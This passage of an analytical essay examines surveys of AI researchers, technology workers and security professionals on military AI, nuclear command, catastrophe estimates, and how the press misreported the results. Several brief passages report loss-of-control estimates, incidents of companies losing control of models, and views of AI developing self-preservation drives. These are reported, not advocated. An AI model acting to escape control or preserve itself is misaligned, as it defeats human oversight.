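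Fewer people would probably act on these intentions than said they would. Four-fifths of the respondents worked in academia and a third were still doing a PhD, so few of them can have expected their employer to start building autonomous weapons. Those who said they would resign also didn't have to follow through. When Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to detect and classify objects, thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018 but only a few resigned. More might have resigned if Maven had been an autonomous weapon.

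Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents supported the decision and 9 per cent opposed it. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns and gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have raised support somewhat.

Researchers may oppose a weapon on principle, so their opposition is weak evidence that they fear a catastrophe. In another part of the survey, respondents rated from 0 to 3 how important it was to manage thirteen AI issues over the next ten years. Treaties against the misuse of autonomous weapons scored 2.47, about the same as most other issues. The risks of US–China competition over AI scored 1.77, by far the lowest, whereas the US public had given them 2.52 a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought these risks were real but doubted that companies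 and governments could manage them. Even so, the low score does not suggest that researchers were preoccupied with great-power war.

### What US technology workers would do for the Pentagon

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills at US companies in spring 2020. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) reported the results in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, whose title quotes two respondents. About 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative, including 7 per cent who felt extremely negative.

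In an experiment within the survey, respondents read one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about making US soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets. The Defense Department was the customer in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from what the technology would be used for.

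The groups were very small, and the 42 per cent is eight people out of nineteen. Chance could move a figure like that by about 22 points in either direction, but the 44-point gap between the two contracts is very unlikely to be due to chance. Very few respondents in this experiment considered resigning, presumably because a headset is very different from an autonomous weapon.

A larger survey by RAND, a US research institute, found a similar pattern. Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers from defence contractors, Silicon Valley companies and the alumni of computer science universities (Executive Gov, 2022). Comparing the two surveys, CSET notes that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with a group of protective and non-battlefield uses, including intercepting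 unmanned weapons by force.

More than three-quarters of each group of RAND's respondents saw Russia and China as serious threats, and nearly 90 per cent of respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against attack. But AI's role in killing troubled many of them. CSET notes significant concern even about AI that only recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a human.

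Both surveys had very low response rates, about 4 per cent for CSET's and 1.1 per cent for RAND's. (CSET's later comparison gives 1.4 per cent for the CSET survey, without explaining the change.) People who dislike the Pentagon may have been much more or much less likely than others to respond. Aiken and colleagues tried removing references to national security from a pilot invitation and saw no clear difference in the response rate. But each pilot went to 300 people and drew about 9 to 18 answers, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

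These answers also predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Aiken and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to take on Defense Department work. Forty per cent of those who already felt positive about such work said a greater foreign threat would, compared with only 9 per cent of those who felt negative. The invasion may therefore have increased willingness mainly among engineers who already felt positive about the work.

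### Why a staff letter does not measure opinion

Staff protests are much better known than these surveys. Aiken and colleagues' results do not support the idea that the technology industry would not work with the Pentagon, an impression created by the 2018 letter about Project Maven.

A letter counts only the people who agree with it, while a survey also counts some of those who disagree. If 3,000 people sign in a company of 100,000, presumably at least 3 per cent of staff object, but the real share could be as high as 100 per cent. Those who did not sign may support the contract, not care about it, not have seen the letter, or fully agree with the letter but fear for their jobs.

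Employees may also sign the same letter for different reasons. One may oppose all military work, another may distrust the current government, and a third may object that management kept quiet about the contract. The number of signatures doesn't measure how many signers would be satisfied if the company added a clause on human control.

The dispute returned in early 2026, when contract talks between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying from the inside to stop Google from signing its own Pentagon deal, but Google signed it.

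Wang (王, 2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), cites a BBC report that the contract allows classified military work for "any lawful government purpose" but rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and several other companies signed similar deals. Whether a respondent to Zhang and colleagues' survey who would resign over an autonomous weapon would also resign over this contract might depend on how much they trusted that the "appropriate" oversight would be adequate.

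In June, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had left over the company's Pentagon contracts. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori objected to current military contracts rather than a speculative AI apocalypse. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely.

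These accounts explain people's reasons far better than a questionnaire can, but a handful of resignations cannot show what most colleagues think. Liguori also said that Google staff fear retaliation and feel watched. If so, a public letter would understate the opposition, and a confidential survey would be particularly useful. Nobody appears to have published one about the 2026 contracts. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter that summer, but it was about the pace of AI development.

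### The 2026 survey of security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) put military questions to people who had mostly worked in government. It ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be made safely. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and two of its staff are among the report's four authors.

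IST found people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions. It sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for a completed questionnaire, and received 111 between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The response rate was 32 per cent, more than twice that of the 2023 Expert Survey. But IST chose most of the people it invited, so the high response rate is little evidence that they were typical.

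All 111 respondents were based in the United States. Eighty-seven per cent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had worked at the Defense Department. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, probably a much higher share than among security officials in general.

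In the foreword, Shanahan and IST's chief executive write that the sample size was designed to avoid excessive bias in either direction. Sample size does not prevent bias, and the report's limitations section says that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue. The results are best read as the views of experienced Americans who already work on AI and security.

### What they fear in nuclear command

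Only 42 respondents answered the optional questions about nuclear weapons. Half of them (21 people) were concerned about integrating current and near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), with 29 per cent very concerned and 21 per cent somewhat concerned. Another 29 per cent (12 people) were neutral or had mixed views, and 21 per cent (9 people) were positive. Even in a random sample of 42, the margin of error on the share concerned would be about 15 percentage points.

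Respondents then ranked their top three risks from AI in nuclear weapons systems:

- 62 per cent included erroneous or ambiguous output from AI
- 62 per cent included automation bias when time is short
- 52 per cent included AI whose workings people cannot see or interpret

At least 24 per cent of respondents must have chosen both of the top two risks. This is sensible because the two work together, since a false output does little harm if officers have the time and inclination to check it. The report confusingly describes the output as a "strategic warning" in one place and as "recommendations" in another. A system that wrongly reports missiles would need different safeguards from one that reports them correctly but gives bad advice.

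In their written answers, respondents feared accidental nuclear use more than a deliberate strike. One described an AI-enabled false warning that speeds up decisions in a crisis and leads to nuclear escalation by mistake. Others worried that a weaker state might build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions. Some mentioned spoofed data, a case where the line between accident and attack is not always clear, because an adversary could deliberately feed false data to a warning system and cause a president to launch by mistake.

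In their comments, respondents objected less to predictable systems, whose reasoning people can trace, than to generative models such as chatbots, whose output operators would have no time to check in a crisis. They trusted current AI with some protective functions in NC3, but hardly at all with command authority. They also saw benefits, mainly in monitoring nuclear weapons and verifying that states keep their agreements.

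When asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems, 72 per cent of respondents backed confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how each state uses AI in NC3. Red lines, or prohibitions on specific uses, had 62 per cent support. Only 26 per cent supported relying on informal norms alone, and 5 per cent wanted to keep AI out of arms control.

### Red lines depend on the use

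All respondents, including those who skipped the nuclear questions, could say which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control NC3 autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| AI must not conduct cyber operations autonomously | 67% |
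| AI must not escalate military operations autonomously | 65% |
| AI must not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI must not be used for mass surveillance | 52% |

The 40-point gap between nuclear decisions and lethal force in general is as striking as the near-unanimity on nuclear decisions. A single question about "military AI" would have hidden that gap, along with those between weapons and logistics among machine learning researchers and between headsets and weather prediction among technology workers.

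Security professionals may be more tolerant of autonomous weapons than machine learning researchers were in 2019, when about three-quarters of the researchers opposed colleagues' work on them. The comparison is loose, because a person can dislike a weapon without wanting to ban it, and not proposing a red line doesn't necessarily mean approving the use. Missile-defence systems that have only seconds to react may also have influenced security professionals' answers more than those of academics.

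The 96 per cent figure is compatible with the finding that 50 per cent were concerned about AI in NC3. Almost everyone can agree that a human should decide on nuclear use while disagreeing about whether AI should help that person interpret radar data. The disagreement is therefore about the part of the system that produced the false alarm of 1980, even though a human made every decision then.

### Error or deliberate attack?

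Speed also worried the full group of 111. Their highest-ranked concern about military AI was that it would accelerate decisions beyond humans' ability to command, which 62 per cent placed in their top three. Lethal systems acting without human authorisation ranked second, followed by adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority. System failures that cause unintended escalation ranked lower.

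Respondents ranked the threats quite differently when asked about AI and national security as a whole. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was by far the most common choice, with 72 per cent putting it in their top three. Security professionals therefore fear accidents more than enemies when the subject is nuclear weapons, but not in general. This may be because enemies could already launch a deliberate nuclear attack before AI, whereas AI adds new ways to make a mistake.

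The order of the options may also have affected the results. IST showed every respondent the same lists in the same order, and people sometimes favour the options they read first. That tendency could easily change the ranking of two close answers, but it is unlikely to explain a lead as large as the one for adversarial misuse.

A majority (54 per cent) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Only 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk, 27 per cent were uncertain, and most of the remaining 12 per cent said it would depend on how states used AI and which of them was ahead. "Escalation" does not have to mean war, let alone nuclear war. When asked how AI would reshape conflict, the largest group (32 per cent) was unsure, while 23 per cent chose new conflict between great powers, 19 per cent chose more frequent regional conflicts, and 15 per cent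 chose no significant change.

### A catastrophe above the acceptable level

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Forty per cent put it at 5 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 10 per cent or higher. Most put the probability of human extinction caused by AI within 50 years below 1 per cent.

Respondents thought a loss of control much more likely than a catastrophe. Their median probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, although the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Many must have had in mind a loss of control that would not kill millions of people. IST's press release presented this median as a share of respondents, stating that 33 per cent "expected that scenario to occur".

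The survey's best-known result compares the risk respondents saw with the risk they would accept. Respondents estimated the probability of catastrophe and chose how much catastrophic risk society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, 12 per cent would tolerate a risk of 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

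IST then checked whether each person's estimate fell in a higher, equal or lower range than their limit. Only 56 people had given a definite answer to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The figure of 61 per cent combines the top two rows and represents 34 people, or 31 per cent of the full sample. The report's executive summary says the figure covers only those who answered both questions, but the press release attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts". The calculation excluded half of the experts, many of them perhaps because they doubted that anyone could put numbers on such things.

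The nine people in the middle row are also hard to classify. Someone who estimates the risk at 2 per cent and would accept 4 per cent could fall in the same range on both questions, though the risk is below their limit. The report's text describes the limit as the maximum risk that society should accept, but a chart caption describes it as an unacceptable level. If respondents took it to mean an unacceptable level, IST was right to count these nine with the people who put the risk above their limit. If they took it to mean the maximum acceptable level, the clear result is a nearly even split, with 25 people putting the risk above their limit and 22 putting it below.

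The full sample's policy preferences were fairly moderate. On AI development, 32 per cent favoured safety, 29 per cent favoured speed and 38 per cent wanted a balance of the two. A respondent might think the risk is too high but still not want the United States to slow down, for example because they expect China to develop the same systems anyway.

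## How survey results reach the press and policymakers

Michael and colleagues posted their results online in August 2022, but newspapers didn't report the 36 per cent figure until April 2023. The paper's abstract covers language understanding, scaling and how badly researchers predict one another's views, but doesn't mention catastrophe. Reporters found the figure in the AI Index, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). By then ChatGPT was famous, and an open letter from Elon Musk and others had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

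### One bar out of 32

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* spends six pages of its public opinion chapter on the NLP survey, with a bar for each of the 32 statements. The chapter labels the catastrophe statement "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", the original paper's shorthand, and doesn't include the statement itself. A reporter who read only the AI Index therefore could not tell that respondents had judged whether a catastrophe was "plausible", or that they were considering the whole century.

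The chapter is also unclear about the number of respondents. It says that 480 people completed the survey and that 68 per cent of them had published at least two papers with the Association for Computational Linguistics. It does not explain that the percentages in the charts cover only that 68 per cent, the 327 people in the target population. A reader would assume that about 173 people (36 per cent of 480) had agreed, when the real number is between about 94 and 118.

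HAI did not promote the figure. The text says that "only 36%" of researchers feel this way, and the list of chapter highlights has three other results from the survey: 77 per cent thought private AI firms had too much influence, 73 per cent thought AI could soon lead to revolutionary change in society, and 41 per cent wanted regulation. The chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, picks out the same three. Reporters had to go to the nineteenth page of the chapter to find the catastrophe. (Another 36 per cent, two pages earlier, agreed that text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language, but that was never going to make headlines.)

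### What changed in the news reports

Fortune and Fox News both ran the story on 10 April. In Fortune, Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, accurately credited the finding to a new Stanford report, but later referred to researchers "surveyed by Stanford" and to "the Stanford researchers surveyed", as if the respondents worked there. Futurism and The Jerusalem Post also called it a Stanford survey. Readers who think a famous university ran the survey will probably trust it more, and they have no reason to look for the paper that describes the open call on Twitter and the 5 per cent response rate.

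Press coverage also made the respondents sound like a broader group. Bove described natural language processing as the branch of computer science "concerned with developing A.I.", which would make NLP researchers the whole field, and the headline said "a third of researchers". Reich's article in The Jerusalem Post, *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could spark nuclear-level disaster*, called them scientists. One subheading, on how AI could lead to "a nuclear catastrophe", dropped the word "level" and so turned a measure of size into a kind of disaster. The article notes that the survey didn't really explain how such a catastrophe would happen, but then discusses AI's uses in nuclear science, which are unrelated to the question.

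Bove's article shows the mistakes a reporter can make when working only from short labels. The AI Index shortened one survey statement to "AGI is an important concern", and Bove reported that 58 per cent of respondents had called AGI an important concern. The original statement was about whether AGI's risks and benefits should be a priority for NLP researchers, so an enthusiast could agree with it. Bove also listed too much focus on scale and on benchmarks among the experts' "most pressing concerns", although nobody had asked them to rank anything. Bove wrote that 36 per cent did not see AI's transformation of society as a positive, but Michael and colleagues reported that 23 per cent of respondents found a catastrophe plausible and also expected NLP research to do good. Roughly two-thirds or more of Bove's 36 per cent were therefore optimistic about their own field.

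Koberg (2023), in the Fox News article *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, described the survey much better in the body than in the headline. Koberg named the NLP community, credited researchers from three universities, gave the statement almost in full and reported that more people had disagreed than agreed. Little of this is in the AI Index, so Koberg must have consulted other sources. But the article misquotes the statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible". The headline and a photo caption also say that the researchers "predict" or "predicted" what AI could do, although those who agreed with the statement said only that such a catastrophe was plausible.

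Al Jazeera's *AI could cause nuclear-level disaster, third of experts tell poll*, published later that week, correctly reported that 327 experts in natural language processing had responded, and added that they did so before ChatGPT came out. The writer had probably opened the original paper, because multiplying the AI Index's numbers (68 per cent of 480) gives 326. Futurism made mistakes about Stanford but included a caveat that most other outlets missed, which was that the statement covered decisions made by AI and not people misusing it.

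The worst version came in a press release from Atlas VPN, a company that sells virtual private networks. It described the 36 per cent as "credible AI experts" who are sure that AI "will" cause such a catastrophe this century. A few paragraphs later, the release contradicts this by saying that they agreed or weakly agreed that a catastrophe "is possible". Electronic Specifier published the release as *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*, and IT-Online in South Africa and IT Edge News also ran it. The release has the same misprint as the Fox News article, "a least as bad" for "at least as bad", so Atlas VPN almost certainly copied the quotation from Fox or from Fox's source.

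| | Who ran the survey | Who answered | What they thought of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | American researchers | NLP researchers (480) | AI decisions could cause one |
| Bove | Stanford | Researchers, experts | AI decisions could lead to one |
| Koberg | Three universities | NLP researchers | It is "possible"; they "predict" it could happen |
| Al Jazeera | – | NLP experts (327) | AI decisions could lead to one |
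| Futurism | Stanford | Researchers | AI could cause one |
| Reich | Stanford | Scientists | They fear AI decisions could spark one |
| Electronic Specifier | American researchers | "Credible AI experts" (480) | AI will cause one |

Changing "plausible" to "will" is a far more serious error than giving 480 respondents for a figure that covers 327, because respondents could have agreed with the original wording even if hardly any of them believed the new one. The wrong number makes the sample look about 50 per cent larger than it was, but at this response rate sample size was not the main problem. It is also an easy mistake. A blog post by Bausch quotes Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, giving the exact "plausible" wording and then describing the 36 per cent as a share of 480 researchers.

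Another error bore directly on policy but drew no attention. The AI Index reports that 41 per cent of respondents thought NLP should be regulated. Futurism and Atlas VPN both replaced "NLP" with "AI" and presented it as puzzling that so few people wanted regulation despite such fears. These views may be consistent, since a researcher could want strict rules for AI in weapons or hospitals but see no need to regulate translation software.

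### Five per cent, ten per cent and three per cent

According to AI Impacts, the paper on the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. When the results of the 2023 survey came out in January 2024, Scientific American noted that the headlines were all much the same: researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical of the coverage. The headline presents a median as a shared view, though about half of the researchers gave a number far above or below it. It also omits the question's other outcome, permanent and severe disempowerment. The article opens with a 5 per cent chance of AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. This mixes up two versions of the question, because the version about losing control of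 AI had a median of 10 per cent. Gizmodo did quote the researchers' own warning that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

An accurate summary can be as short as an inaccurate one. Scientific American wrote that half of respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more, which explains the median without using the word.

A year earlier, a different claim was circulating, that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, blamed the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, for spreading it. The claim came from the 2022 Expert Survey, which had 738 respondents and asked different groups differently worded questions about extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent for one version and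 10 per cent for another. When the results came out, Grace (2022) suggested that the medians might differ only because different people answered each version, and that the true median might be close to the divide between the two. People who repeated the claim used the higher figure and left out the question's mention of disempowerment.

Sundin was right that the claim went beyond the evidence, but a flat "no" does too. In the larger survey of 2023, about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Nobody has shown that this holds for all AI researchers, since those who were worried may have been more likely to answer.

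These headlines also led to criticism of the survey itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' funding from organisations that support effective altruism had shaped the questions. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to make the sample less biased. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that the survey was designed to produce a particular result, but people who already take extinction seriously may still write questions that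 reflect their view.

Headlines can also make researchers sound calmer than they are. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) uses the UCL survey, but the 3 per cent are only those who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The article also cites another survey, in which more than three-quarters of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A small website's headline matters little by itself, but the UCL team had written a similar one. Karanam asked in the title of an article whether AI researchers were concerned about the existential threat, and answered, "Our survey suggests not", although the survey suggests only that it is seldom their greatest concern.

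Surveyors can misreport a result in other ways too. When the Forecasting Research Institute presented its expert panel to an online forum in 2025, *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later pick the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", and that everyone else would choose something slower, would be reported as seeing a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report. Reporters, who did not write the question and may have only an afternoon to write the story, can understandably make the same mistake.

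### Do policymakers use these surveys?

The people who run and republish surveys want policymakers to read them. Stanford HAI lists policymakers first among the AI Index's intended readers, ahead of researchers, executives and journalists. The Forecasting Research Institute even chose its respondents with policymakers in mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes recruiting experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult": highly cited scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential people at non-profit organisations.

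The Expert Survey had a different aim, which was to describe everyone who had published at certain venues. A panel of prominent experts gives a minister a good idea of what a series of private meetings would have produced, but nobody can steer the result by choosing whom to invite on the day. However, experts are prominent partly because governments and the press already listen to them. If the people who get this attention share a blind spot, for instance about Chinese doctrine, the panel will probably have it too.

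Policymakers may not read a survey that was meant for them. A bill, hearing transcript or official paper that cited one of these figures would show that somebody in government had seen it, but a politician may have settled on the policy first and looked for a number afterwards. Timing is also weak evidence of influence. Several articles in April 2023 mentioned the 36 per cent figure alongside the open letter calling for a pause, but the letter came out in March, before the AI Index had made the figure news, so their appearing together does not show that one prompted the other.

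Some evidence suggests that years of survey headlines had made less impression than one might expect. In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at figures such as 10 or 20 per cent, and reports that the subject had suddenly become a gut-level question for lawmakers. Nearly three years earlier, half of the respondents to a widely reported survey of 2,778 researchers had already put the probability at about 10 per cent or more. The resignation of a named researcher over the risk apparently had an effect that these anonymous responses had not.

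Surveys may also be useful in diplomacy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies they think most promising, as a first step towards agreeing when it is safe to continue development. According to the paper, the answers would probably be contradictory at present, with no clear majority, but the hope is to find unexpected points of agreement across the two countries. It would be enough for each side to learn that some of the other side's experts feared the same accident, even if the survey had no predictive value. Existing surveys reached too few researchers in China to do this well.

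### What a figure can justify

People cite these surveys to show that concern about AI is not a fringe view, to estimate the risk, and to argue for a policy. A figure that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

The surveys' strongest evidence is that some serious researchers worry about AI catastrophe. About a hundred published NLP researchers agreed that a nuclear-scale catastrophe was plausible, and about 620 of the AI researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023 gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. A low response rate does not change these counts. "A third of researchers" is a stronger claim, because it also depends on the views of people who did not answer.

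The 36 per cent figure is no use as an estimate of risk because it is not a probability. The Expert Survey's 5 per cent is a probability, and Grace argues that it deserves attention because governments cannot avoid guessing. A decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully depends on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. When no trustworthy model exists, Grace would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. But Grace also thinks such rough numbers should usually prompt urgent and more careful analysis of the risks, rather than action based on the exact figures. Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part because of how the questions were framed, similarly wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Karanam claims less for the UCL results, valuing them as evidence of how researchers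 perceive the risks and not as predictions.

Arguing for a policy takes more than a probability. In the simplest case,

expected benefit = p × e × L

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, e is the fraction of that risk the policy would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. If p is 5 per cent, L is 10 million deaths and the policy would remove a tenth of the risk, the expected benefit is 50,000 lives, to set against whatever the policy costs. A survey of AI researchers can offer a rough p. It says nothing about e unless somebody asks, and e may be zero if the policy deals with the wrong cause.

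*Survey*, from the news digest Improve the News, presented two opposing arguments. One side argued that if a third of researchers warn of a major catastrophe, and nearly three-quarters think AI could soon transform society, it is time to pause. The other argued that AI will help with problems such as climate change. Neither side considered whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely, or by how much.

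The same problem arises when someone cites the 36 per cent figure to support a rule on nuclear weapons. A law allowing only humans to order a nuclear launch could reduce the risk of war by mistake, but it would do nothing about an engineered pathogen and little about a president who believes a false warning. Nobody knows how many of the 36 per cent were thinking of war, so their answers can't show how much of what they feared such a law would prevent.

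It is better to ask about the policy itself, because reporters then don't have to work out what respondents want. For example, 96 per cent of security professionals told the Institute for Security and Technology that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Open letters have the same advantage. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

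Answers about policy can also go out of date quickly. IST closed its survey in July 2026 and published the results in September. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, said that recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models all happened after the survey closed and would surely have affected the answers.

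## How extreme positions affect the debate on military AI

A common explanation for the slow progress on rules for military AI is that people with extreme views, who treat an AI catastrophe as near-certain or dismiss it outright, make agreement harder to reach. O'Donovan and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the debate about AI in general. They write that the current debate may be alienating the public and discouraging people from taking part, but their survey did not measure either effect.

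### Who holds which position

Few people hold the most extreme views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives two examples. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said that they tempt AI companies because they help with recruitment.

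Some of the best-known warnings are less certain than they sound. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, agreed and put the odds above 10 per cent. That is at least twice the median in the 2023 Expert Survey, but someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance still expects humanity to survive.

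Other critics think such warnings distract from what armed forces are already doing with AI. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the technology industry is too busy imagining doomsdays to notice a real danger of war between nuclear powers. Biddle also writes that the incident in the title could have led to human extinction, so the disagreement with Coxon is about what might cause a catastrophe.

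Campaigners and governments also hold strong positions on rules. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, uses the web page for its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* to invite visitors to sign a call for "a treaty banning killer robots", although it describes its policy more mildly, as new international law to ensure human control over force. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

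The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia contends that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither position depends on a view about extinction, since a government can reject binding limits simply because it wants the weapons. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, campaigns both against superintelligence and for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Extreme beliefs about risk and extreme policy demands should therefore be assessed separately.

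### How extreme views could prevent agreement

Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at zero sees no benefit in any safeguard against it, even one that is easy to adopt. Near-certainty is a less direct obstacle to safeguards, because a person who puts the probability at 99 per cent should welcome even a small reduction. It becomes an obstacle when people also believe that small measures achieve nothing, or that a weak treaty would reduce the pressure on governments to do more.

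Someone who dismisses a predicted catastrophe has reason to reject only the safeguards against that catastrophe. A person who finds runaway AI absurd may still worry that a chatbot will misread a radar signal. But people often argue about "military AI" as a single subject, and may then reject a rule they would have accepted on its own. Among the Institute for Security and Technology's security professionals, for example, 96 per cent backed human control of nuclear decisions and 56 per cent backed human authorisation of lethal force. If they had to accept both rules or neither, between 52 and 56 per cent could be expected to accept both.

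Extreme positions may also take attention away from practical questions. A minister who spends a month on superintelligence has less time for the procedures that officers follow when an AI system reports an attack. There is some evidence against this, at least for the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, the experiments measured concern rather than working time, which ministers and editors have to ration.

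People may also misjudge what the other side wants. The research group More in Common reported in 2019 that US Democrats and Republicans thought about 55 per cent of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30 per cent. AI researchers could similarly misjudge each other. In the meta-questions of the 2022 survey, their average guesses about their colleagues' views were almost exactly right on catastrophe but wrong by 30 percentage points on scaling. A diplomat who thinks campaigners want to ban every military use of AI may refuse to start talks about one use, even if the campaigners would have settled for that.

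A forum that decides by consensus makes all of these problems worse, because one refusal is enough to stop an agreement. If each of n states accepts a text with probability q, and they decide independently, then

chance of agreement = qⁿ

If 128 states each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28 per cent. Real states influence one another and trade concessions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why broad support may not be enough for unanimous agreement.

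### Are experts really in two camps?

Field looked for patterns in the beliefs of 111 AI experts and describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group also tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner than the second.

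This difference could matter for weapons, although the survey did not ask about them. Someone who trusts the off switch may be satisfied if a human supervises a drone fleet and can stop it. Someone who doubts the switch would want a human to approve each attack, or no fleet at all. Both could still accept that only a human should order a nuclear launch.

The camps may be less distinct than their labels suggest. Field found statements that people tended to agree or disagree with together, but this does not show that the people fall into two groups. The same correlations would appear if most experts were in the middle, with a few at each end. The average answer to whether catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to neutral. But answers varied a lot, so the average does not show whether most experts were near the middle.

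Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the safety-research concept of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts. These gaps on both sides are a reason to expect misunderstandings when the two groups meet.

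Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak:

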